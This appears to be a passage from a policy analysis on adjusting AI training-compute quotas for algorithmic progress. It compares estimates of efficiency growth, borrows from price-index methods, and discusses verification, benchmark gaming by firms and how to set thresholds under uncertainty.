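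| Family | Points per tenfold increase | Gain from algorithms, points a year | Growth of A per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

At the average slope of 0.39, the gain from algorithms is 0.30 points a year. The central estimate is therefore 10^(0.30/0.39), or a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50 across the families.

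Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. They cannot explain why its slope is so low, but they have no strong reason to leave it out. The other two families alone would put the rate at 4 or 5.

They also tried the simpler regression on all models with known compute. As expected, it gives a steeper slope, 0.51, and slower algorithmic progress, 2.7 times a year. Both this estimate and the earlier estimate of 6 track the most capable models of their time. Tracking the models with the most capability for their compute raises the estimates to 3.5 and 9, respectively. Tracking the most capable models suits a forecast of what the leading developers will do next. A regulator would have more reason to watch the most efficient models, because they get the most out of a fixed compute allowance.

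### What the other estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from an earlier paper that Ho also led, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The interval around that estimate, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a 1.8- to 6.4-fold fall a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study.

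That estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run before fine-tuning, and assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, concedes that this assumption is clearly false. It cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

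In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) gets much higher figures by measuring how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Scher chooses a score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and lists every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. Unlike the regression, this comparison needs only a ranking of models, so the spacing of the scale does not matter.

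Scher repeated the exercise for 12 scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement is 57-fold. Individual results range from 2.1-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from six models released within seven months, and the lowest from two models released five weeks apart.

Turning short periods into annual rates can produce absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly over a year, that fivefold reduction becomes a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

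One reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove Scher's results, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median. The objection that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks remains unanswered, as does the point that reasoning models do more of their computing after training, which a count of training operations leaves out. Scher's overall expectation for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

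| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, most capable models | to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher, median | Least compute yet for a given score | 2023–2025 | 16-fold |
| Scher, weighted average | Least compute yet for a given score | 2023–2025 | 57-fold |
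| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including fine-tuning | current rate | 10-fold (2 to 50, 80% interval) |

*The Price of Progress* makes a separate calculation from prices, measuring how quickly a fixed benchmark score gets cheaper. To isolate the part of the fall due to algorithms, it looks only at models that anyone can download and removes the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the result as 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate and a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but the price figure measures efficiency in running finished models, so it supports the training figure only if training and running efficiency improve together.

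Catch-up progress is faster partly because later developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute spent on the teacher. A quota that counted only the final run would therefore let a developer with access to a strong teacher train a much better model than the quota was meant to allow. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it.

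Better data may explain much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from newer training data with the gains from newer model designs, starting from the methods of 2019. On what the paper calls a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. A regulator who tracked only published changes in model design could miss that progress.

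The rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, later models mostly stayed within the limits estimated from earlier ones, but on mathematics the limit kept rising. A multiplier based on the four benchmarks would be close to 1, although a test can also hide progress when models already score near the maximum. The choice of benchmarks could therefore determine whether a quota shrinks.

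### Gains that grow with the size of the model

All these estimates use the same multiplier for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023.

They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network developers used before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, text processing and a design called mixture of experts brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

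They then compared the two types of network at different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the size of typical leading models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logs, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data. These are the two changes that help large models most.

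Epoch AI points out that the calculation extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 FLOP to 2023 models that used 1.3 × 10^22, over 100,000 times as much. A small error in the measured trend would therefore change the total greatly, and the result still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. The finding that gains differ with size is better supported than any particular multiplier.

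If gains do depend on size, the measured rate depends on what the regulator compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, in a series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture of experts, efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Efficiency relative to LSTMs rises even without new inventions, because larger models gain more from the same invention. Whelan's figures for US growth in 1998 depended on the choice of base year in much the same way.

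### The multiplier that holds capability constant

An invented example shows which comparison to use when setting a quota. An old training method scores 100 points at 10^21 FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 104 points at 10^21 FLOP and gains 12 points with each tenfold increase.

| Training compute | Score, old method | Score, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new |
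|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 100 | 104 | 2.5 times as much |
| 10^23 | 120 | 128 | 6.3 times as much |
| 10^25 | 140 | 152 | 16 times as much |

Suppose a regulator capped training at 10^25 FLOP when only the old method existed, which limited models to 140 points. The new method reaches 140 points at 10^24 FLOP, so keeping the same limit means dividing the cap by 10. Dividing by 16, the multiplier at 10^25 FLOP, would lower the limit to 137.6 points.

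The two divisors differ in much the same way as the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, but a regulator that wants to hold capability at its base-year level should use the divisor of 10 instead of averaging the two. It needs to know how little compute now suffices to reach the old level, which is what catch-up estimates try to measure.

That does not make Scher's 16 or 57 the right number. Those rates come from a period when developers could learn from ever larger models, and a binding quota would stop larger ones from appearing. Models trained before the quota could still serve as teachers, so catch-up would probably slow but not stop.

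A quota might slow other kinds of progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and progress eventually stops if compute stays fixed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But researchers with small allowances would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. A regulator would therefore have to measure A again after the quota took effect instead of projecting the earlier rate.

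### A quota of 10^25 adjusted operations

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a similar adjustment to a compute limit. Under their plan, an expert panel could revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would measure performance with a broad set of tests and add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They leave the choice of tests to further research and do not give a formula.

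The following unit is an illustration of what a formula could look like:

adjusted compute = operations × A

A quota of Q adjusted operations then permits Q ÷ A actual operations. Suppose the limit for a single training run is 10^25 adjusted operations and A starts at 1. The table shows how the allowance of actual operations would shrink under four estimated growth rates for A. The third column gives the number of A100 chips that could use up the allowance in a week at their rated speed. The last column gives the time it would take for the allowance to shrink to what a single A100 could do in a year.

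| Growth of A per year | Allowance after two years | A100s for a week | Years until one A100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/9, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5,900 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1/36, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,500 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 1/256, or 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 210 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 1/3,600, or 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 15 | 1.7 |

With the lowest rate, the quota after two years allows a training run that needs a large data center, while with the highest it allows only one that fits in a small office. Both rates come from serious attempts to measure progress.

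The last column shows a limit of the approach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, but that a government can enforce it only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters. If one consumer chip were enough, compute-based rules would probably no longer work. A regulator could use a correct index to see when this point was near, but not to postpone it. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

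An error in A affects capability less than it affects the allowance. Suppose A actually grows sixfold a year, but the regulator assumes threefold. After two years, the quota permits four times as much compute as intended. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the excess adds 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 points. In the first invented case, algorithms alone add that much in about nine months. If the regulator assumes sixteenfold growth, the allowance is a seventh of what it should be, and the best permitted model falls 8.5 points short. The developer could use about 210 chips for the week instead of 1,500.

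Errors in the rate also compound. If the assumed rate were 3 and the true rate were 6, the quota would be 32 times too large after five years.

### Ranges, lags and caps

The regulator could acknowledge the uncertainty by publishing a range and setting two limits. It would ban runs above the upper limit, allow runs below the lower one and require tests for anything in between. With Epoch AI's 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold a year, a quota of 10^25 gives limits of 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^23 after one year.

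After two years at the same rates, the limits are 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21, more than 600 times apart. Most training runs of any interest would then fall between them, and the regulator would rely on the tests for nearly all its decisions. A range is therefore most useful if the regulator can narrow it every year by measuring A again.

A lagged index uses last year's multiplier. This gives researchers time to test new models and correct mistakes, and developers know their next allowance a year ahead. However, the quota is always too loose because it doesn't account for the latest year of progress. The regulator can compensate for steady progress by starting with a lower limit, but the gap widens if progress speeds up.

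Alternatively, the regulator could cap how much A may rise in one year, to protect developers from a sudden jump. By one estimate that Epoch AI lists, the gain from early reasoning models was roughly 10-fold on some benchmarks. Without a cap, such a gain would cut every allowance to a tenth of its previous size as soon as the index recorded it.

The next table assumes that A actually grows sixfold each year. It compares an exact quota with one that uses last year's multiplier and one that lets A rise no more than fourfold a year.

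| | Exact allowance | One-year lag | Yearly cap of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The quota is always 6 times too large with the lag, whereas with the cap it is 1.5 times too large after one year, but the error keeps growing and passes 6 times in the fifth year. A yearly cap therefore needs a rule that carries any increase above the cap forward to later years. The index can then catch up, but only if progress slows.

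Holding A fixed within each quota period, as the table of chip weights is, would give developers more certainty. But three years seems too long to hold it fixed, because if algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the limit would be 216 times too loose by the end of the period.

### The case for plain operations

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute for now. Their first objection is that it requires choosing a performance measure. Test loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, changes smoothly with compute but may be a poor guide to what the model can do in practice. Benchmarks are closer to practical abilities, but scores can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester phrases the questions and how much fine-tuning the model has had. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose. Publishing effective compute next to plain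 compute would also reveal how good a developer's methods are.

Still, they wrote that the measure could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if it had a standard set of benchmarks.

Several of these objections apply to a separate multiplier for each developer. In the illustrative quota, the regulator calculates one multiplier, A, for the whole industry from finished models, so the quota keeps the practical advantages of a plain count.

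A common multiplier still treats all developers as equally efficient. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as the index implies can train a model with three times the intended effective compute. If the regulator instead bases A on the most efficient developer, everyone else gets less effective compute than intended. Developers would also have a reason to keep their best methods secret, since publishing an efficient model would lower their allowance.

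Effective compute has been easier to use inside companies. Heim and Koessler cite safety policies from 2023 and 2024 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it to decide when to test a model during development. A developer might run new tests whenever effective compute has risen fourfold, which could mean twice the operations with methods twice as efficient. The developer can compare its old and new methods directly by training small models with each. An error in that comparison changes when a test happens but does not affect anyone's right to use chips.

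Forecasters were still using effective compute in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in computing per dollar, growth in spending and growth in algorithmic efficiency to get a deliberately conservative tenfold increase a year. The first two factors are about 1.5 and 2.5, so the third must be about 2.7. With the newer estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which the paper also mentions, the total would be more than 20-fold. Rules for developers, such as those in the EU's AI Act, were still set in unadjusted operations, as is Barnett's proposed threshold.

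Even a perfect A would not determine how fast a limit should fall. Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as the most a limit would need to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself against a model of given capability. A regulator who accepted this could lower the limit enough to offset only part of the growth in A. If A grows sixfold a year and the regulator offsets half of that growth in logs, the limit falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. Effective compute under the limit would then also rise about 2.4-fold a year, which is safe only if defenses improve quickly enough.

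## Where the analogy with price statistics holds and where it fails

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare effective compute to an inflation adjustment. A law could set its limit at 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, much as a contract can state a sum in 2023 dollars. They add that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

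Hedonic adjustment of computer prices relies on six premises:

1. A product's quality stays the same after the statistician counts it.
2. A market sets a price for each characteristic that matters.
3. Anyone can find out what the characteristics are.
4. Firms do not act to move the index.
5. The average is what matters.
6. People can live with errors.

Not all six hold fully even for computers. They are all weaker for a compute quota, though some of the problems are easy to fix.

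### Chips that improve after the sale

The Bureau of Economic Analysis values a computer by its speed and memory in the year a firm buys it. Better software may later improve the same machine's performance. ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, notes that scores on SPEC's tests typically rise on the same hardware as the tests age, because vendors keep improving their compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. Statisticians can usually ignore such gains.

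In AI the gains are too large to ignore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run and that a more efficient way of running models cuts costs immediately, neither of which requires a new chip.

A country might own 1,000 chips in the base year and buy 500 identical ones a year later, when the efficiency multiplier A has risen to 3. If the regulator fixes each chip's quality at purchase, it counts 1,000 × 1 + 500 × 3 = 2,500 units. But the old chips can run the new algorithm too, so the correct count is 1,500 × 3 = 4,500.

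Multiplying the whole stock by the current A corrects the arithmetic but burdens owners. If the country had bought no more chips and its limit was 1,000 units, it would now hold 3,000 units and have to switch off two thirds of its chips, perhaps because of a discovery made abroad. A limit on operations per training run is less disruptive because it applies only to new runs and lets owners use their chips for other work.

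A quota probably would not slow research enough to make this re-rating unnecessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many past innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019) or a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. But this count gives every innovation equal weight, and two changes may account for most of the efficiency gain since 2012, so a cap's effect depends heavily on which innovations it blocks.

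### Compute at the time of use

A trained model's quality also depends on how much compute is used to run it, which is called inference. The same model can answer at once, reason at length first, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. A quota on training compute doesn't count this extra work.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing training-compute threshold imposes any obligation on inference. In its illustration, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but may take only 10^24 in a model that uses longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

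Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many answers the user needs. If the large model uses 10^15 FLOP per answer and the small one 10^17 (both figures are invented), the small model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^16 per answer. It therefore uses less compute in total for fewer than a billion answers. A company with millions of customers would probably train the large model. Someone who wanted a few hundred answers about building a weapon would do better with the small one, which could fit under a training quota.

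In a joint essay, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably builds on it. GPT-4o scores 48 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scores 77 percent. The additional training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a count of training operations would hardly change. That compute figure is a guess. Because o1-high also reasons for longer before it answers, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from training.

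*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes both kinds of compute:

score = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute)

If the weights are equal, a hundredfold cut in training compute and a hundredfold increase in inference compute cancel out. If w₂ is half of w₁, offsetting the same cut takes a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. The paper calls the measure imperfect. The weights resemble hedonic coefficients, and a regulator would have to re-estimate them as methods changed.

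It is also unclear which inference figure to use, because a model has a single total for training compute but can use different amounts of inference compute per answer. Pistillo and colleagues note that developers rarely publish data on inference compute. The regulator could instead test each model at several fixed inference budgets and publish its score at each budget.

A quota on chips covers inference automatically, since the count does not depend on how the chips are used. But it would have to cover very small users. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Very heavy inference might still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

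Some compute also goes uncounted during development. Epoch AI gives the example of reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. If a developer moves work into an uncounted category, its next model will score higher relative to the compute the developer reports. The measured A then rises and the quota tightens for everyone, including developers who have changed nothing. Epoch AI thinks periodic updates to a threshold could account for improvements in pre-training algorithms alone, but are probably insufficient while the whole training process keeps changing.

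### Danger has no price

In 1999, buyers of desktop computers paid about $1.69 for an extra megabyte of memory. Danger to other people doesn't raise the price of an AI model in this way. A model that can help design a pathogen may cost the same as one that can't, because few customers want that ability. A price index therefore gives the ability almost no weight.

The adjusted unit avoids this problem by using benchmark scores instead of prices. But someone has to decide how much a gain in virology counts relative to a gain in writing, and market prices can't provide those weights. When economists disagreed over how to measure chip quality, they could check which measures best explained prices. The equivalent evidence for danger would be a record of accidents and attacks, which regulators hope to prevent.

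One possible fix is to set separate compute thresholds for dangerous fields, since some specialized models need little compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and trained for only a few weeks on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. But a general model could train on every known protein sequence and stay below the ordinary threshold of 10^26 operations, and the lower threshold would not apply because most of its data was not biological.

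A binding quota also distorts the prices themselves. Take two chips that count the same under the quota, although one does 20 percent more useful work (the numbers are invented):

| | First chip | Second chip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of its work to a buyer | $100 | $120 | $20 |
| Price without a quota, near production cost | $60 | $62 | $2 |
| Price when the quota prevents further supply | $100 | $120 | $20 |

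The quota multiplies the price difference by ten, although neither chip has changed. A hedonic regression would wrongly estimate a large increase in the second chip's advantage.

The regulator can still use such a premium to check a conversion table, even if it should not use prices to set the weights. If two chips have the same official weight but very different prices, the unit probably leaves out something buyers want, as Total Processing Performance left out the H20's fast memory.

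### Secret methods and self-reported compute

Computer makers publish their specifications, and SPEC requires anyone who publishes a score to describe the test conditions well enough for others to reproduce the score. AI developers disclose much less. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had confident estimates of training compute for only some of the notable models they compared.

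Governments mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, the former US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none of them has an independent technical way to verify those reports.

To calculate A, the regulator needs a model's compute and score but not a description of its algorithm, so secrecy about methods is a smaller problem than delay. If A grows sixfold a year and a developer uses a new method for six months before releasing a model, the developer's own multiplier may be √6, or about 2.4, times the published one.

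Disclosure rules could shorten the delay by requiring confidential reports on unreleased models. Auditors can already roughly check the compute used on rented chips, because cloud companies keep billing records of chip-hours. If the records show 5,000 A100s rented for ten weeks, the run cannot have used more than about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. A developer that owns its data center has no such outside record.

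An exact count would need a meter on the chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and anyone with firmware access can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Scores that firms want to raise or lower

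Computer makers gain from high benchmark scores, and some tune their products to the benchmarks. Intel's 2022 compiler included an optimization that sped up one of the ten programs in a SPEC suite by using advance knowledge of that program's code and data. SPEC ruled that the technique was too little use for other programs and stopped publishing results that relied on it. The Tom's Hardware article *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results now carry a warning.

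ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with 60-core Intel chips, one tested with the old compiler, which had the optimization, and the other with a version without it. The second server had newer, faster chips and won nine of the ten tests, but it clearly lost the one that the optimization affects. The article estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage.

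The effect on the total is small because the overall score is a geometric mean. SPEC (2022) lists one of the affected results, for a Dell server with ten separate ratios and an overall score of 11.1. If the optimization had made the one program 50 percent faster (an invented figure), the overall score would have risen by 1.5^(1/10) − 1, or about 4 percent. A broad benchmark therefore limits how much a single optimization can raise the score, but a regression can magnify the error again. With the coefficient of 1.65 from the earlier chip regressions, a score 4 percent too high would count as about 7 percent of extra quality.

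SPEC added the warnings only after Intel had released a compiler without the optimization. By then, most of a generation of Intel's server chips had inflated scores on record.

SPEC has since written more detailed rules for its 2026 suites. They ban any "benchmark special", a technique tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to real software. A vendor can defend a technique by showing that it speeds up an independently written, real program by more than 1.75 percent, based on the median of ten runs with it and ten without. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a training change that raises a benchmark score also helps with independently written tasks.

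SPEC assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor. It relies on peer review, reproducible results and its right to demand a new test. This works fairly well against exaggeration, because other testers fail to reach an exaggerated speed.

Under a quota, firms would want low scores, and reproducing a low score proves very little, because nobody knows it was too low until someone finds a better way of using the model. Developers could also deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests. For models on sale, customers partly offset this incentive because they use the same benchmarks to choose what to buy. For internal models, the regulator would have to run its own tests, use the best score anyone obtained, and perhaps pay outsiders who find a higher one.

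Developers also have a reason to understate their compute to stay under the limit. If a model used 10^24 operations and matches a base-year model that used 6 × 10^24, A is 6. If its developer reports only half of the operations, A appears to be 12, and an index based on this model would set everyone's next allowance at half of what it should be. Rivals would therefore have good reason to challenge a suspicious report, if the regulator let them see it.

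### The most efficient developer

A consumer price index averages over so many purchases that one unusually cheap shop barely affects it. But a compute quota may be meant to prevent even a single dangerous model, and the most efficient developer is the most likely to train one within the limit.

The best developer can be much more efficient than the average one. If developers' efficiencies are lognormally distributed, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the best of 20 developers is typically about 3.7 times as efficient as the average, and the best of 100 about 5.7 times. Even a correct average therefore becomes less protective as more developers enter the field.

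Dividing the cap by 3.7 would hold the best of the 20 to the intended effective compute, but it would leave the average developer with only 27 percent of that amount. Basing A on the most efficient models would also make the index depend on very few observations, so one misreported compute figure could change everyone's allowance.

The average is a better guide when the limit applies to totals, as in a treaty that divides the world's computing among states. It is also a better guide when compute is used as a filter to select models for closer examination, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. Regulators can then use other criteria, such as benchmark results, to catch an unusually efficient model that the filter misses, whereas a strict cap has no second stage unless they add one.

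### The cost of a wrong number

If an agency overstates inflation, pensions rise too fast and taxpayers pay too little. This can be expensive, but a government can correct it later. A quota that is too tight also does mostly reversible harm. Developers go without some useful models until the limit rises and they can train them. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but would let people keep using current AI systems.

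A quota that is too loose may allow someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, also an author of that proposal, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five, including the development of such a model, as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a state deleted the model, it might be unable to prove to other states that no copy remained. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

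When errors in one direction cost more, the regulator should not use the middle estimate. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of the error in logs, and an error on the loose side costs k times as much as an equal error on the tight side, the best choice is the estimate at this point in the range:

quantile of A = k ÷ (k + 1)

With k = 1, this is the median. With k = 9, it is the 90th percentile, which is 50-fold a year based on Epoch AI's range, compared with a best guess of tenfold. At the 50-fold rate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 2 × 10^23 after one year, while at the tenfold rate it would fall to 10^24.

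The regulator should apply this margin to the total change since the base year. Applying it to each year's growth would compound it, making the cap 1/125 of the central estimate after three years.

People will disagree about the value of k in the formula. Someone who thinks the next few generations of models are harmless would set k below 1 and choose a looser cap than the median implies, while someone who fears human extinction might consider any finite k too low. A better index would narrow the range for A, but it would not reduce their disagreement about k.

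### The strongest case for the analogy

The best argument for adjusting is that setting a fixed FLOP limit also means assuming that algorithms do not improve. Gordon made the same point about quality change in consumer prices. Most estimates of algorithmic progress contradict that assumption, and even a rough correction would usually be more accurate than none.

The analogy holds especially well for hardware conversion tables, because a chip's arithmetic speed and memory are public, testable and fixed at the factory. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would need such a table, since it would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Measured by Total Processing Performance, that limit allows up to seven B200s or 106 H20s.

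However, that many H20s would be excellent for running models, because only 13 of them equal 16 H100s by memory speed. The table therefore needs separate columns for training and inference, and the regulator can apply whichever gives the lower limit.

The practice of publishing methods also transfers to a capability index. SPEC supplies the same source code to every tester, sets rules for repeated runs and replaces its tests when they age. SPEC says it retired its 2017 suites on 17 November 2026, after releasing the 2026 ones. A capability index would need new tests at least as often, since models soon reach the top score on a benchmark. The regulator could also follow the economists who ran 512 regressions on the same chips, and publish the growth of A under every reasonable choice of benchmark and model. This would take little work and show which choices mattered.

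### A plain cap with an index as adviser

States could agree on a plain number of operations and lower it by negotiation, using the index as evidence, instead of writing A into the quota. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The table converts operations per second to H100s using the chip's rated 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Training license or monitoring above | Processing-speed ban above | Processing-speed license or monitoring above |
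|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not set | not set | not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | not set | 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The thresholds in the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000. If A grows sixfold a year, that gap equals almost four years of algorithmic progress, so the choice of starting level matters more than the first few years of adjustment under any index.

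Scher and colleagues chose the lowest ban because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. The ban, at 10^24 FLOP, would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The parties could change the thresholds later. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the growth of A.

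A plain cap keeps the practical advantages of an unadjusted count, and a revised benchmark score cannot immediately put anyone in breach. Negotiators can also consider factors that A leaves out, such as better defenses or a sudden jump that statisticians do not yet understand.

The weakness is that the cap loosens when nobody revises it, as with the EU's threshold of 10^25. If negotiations fail for two years while A grows sixfold a year, the cap becomes 36 times too loose. A fixed timetable for revisions may help. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that US agencies were more likely to review a rule when the law set a clear interval for doing so.

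A stronger remedy is to reverse the default, so that the cap falls by a set factor each year unless the parties agree on another figure. With a factor of four, two years without agreement would leave the cap 2.25 times too loose instead of 36 times. The parties would then use the index to argue over whether to depart from the schedule, and a state that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade the others.

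The hardware limits have to fall along with the training cap. Sixteen H100s running at their rated speed need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the cap drops to a sixth of that, the same chips can exceed it in about four months outside any monitored facility. Keeping the two-year margin would require lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to two or three.
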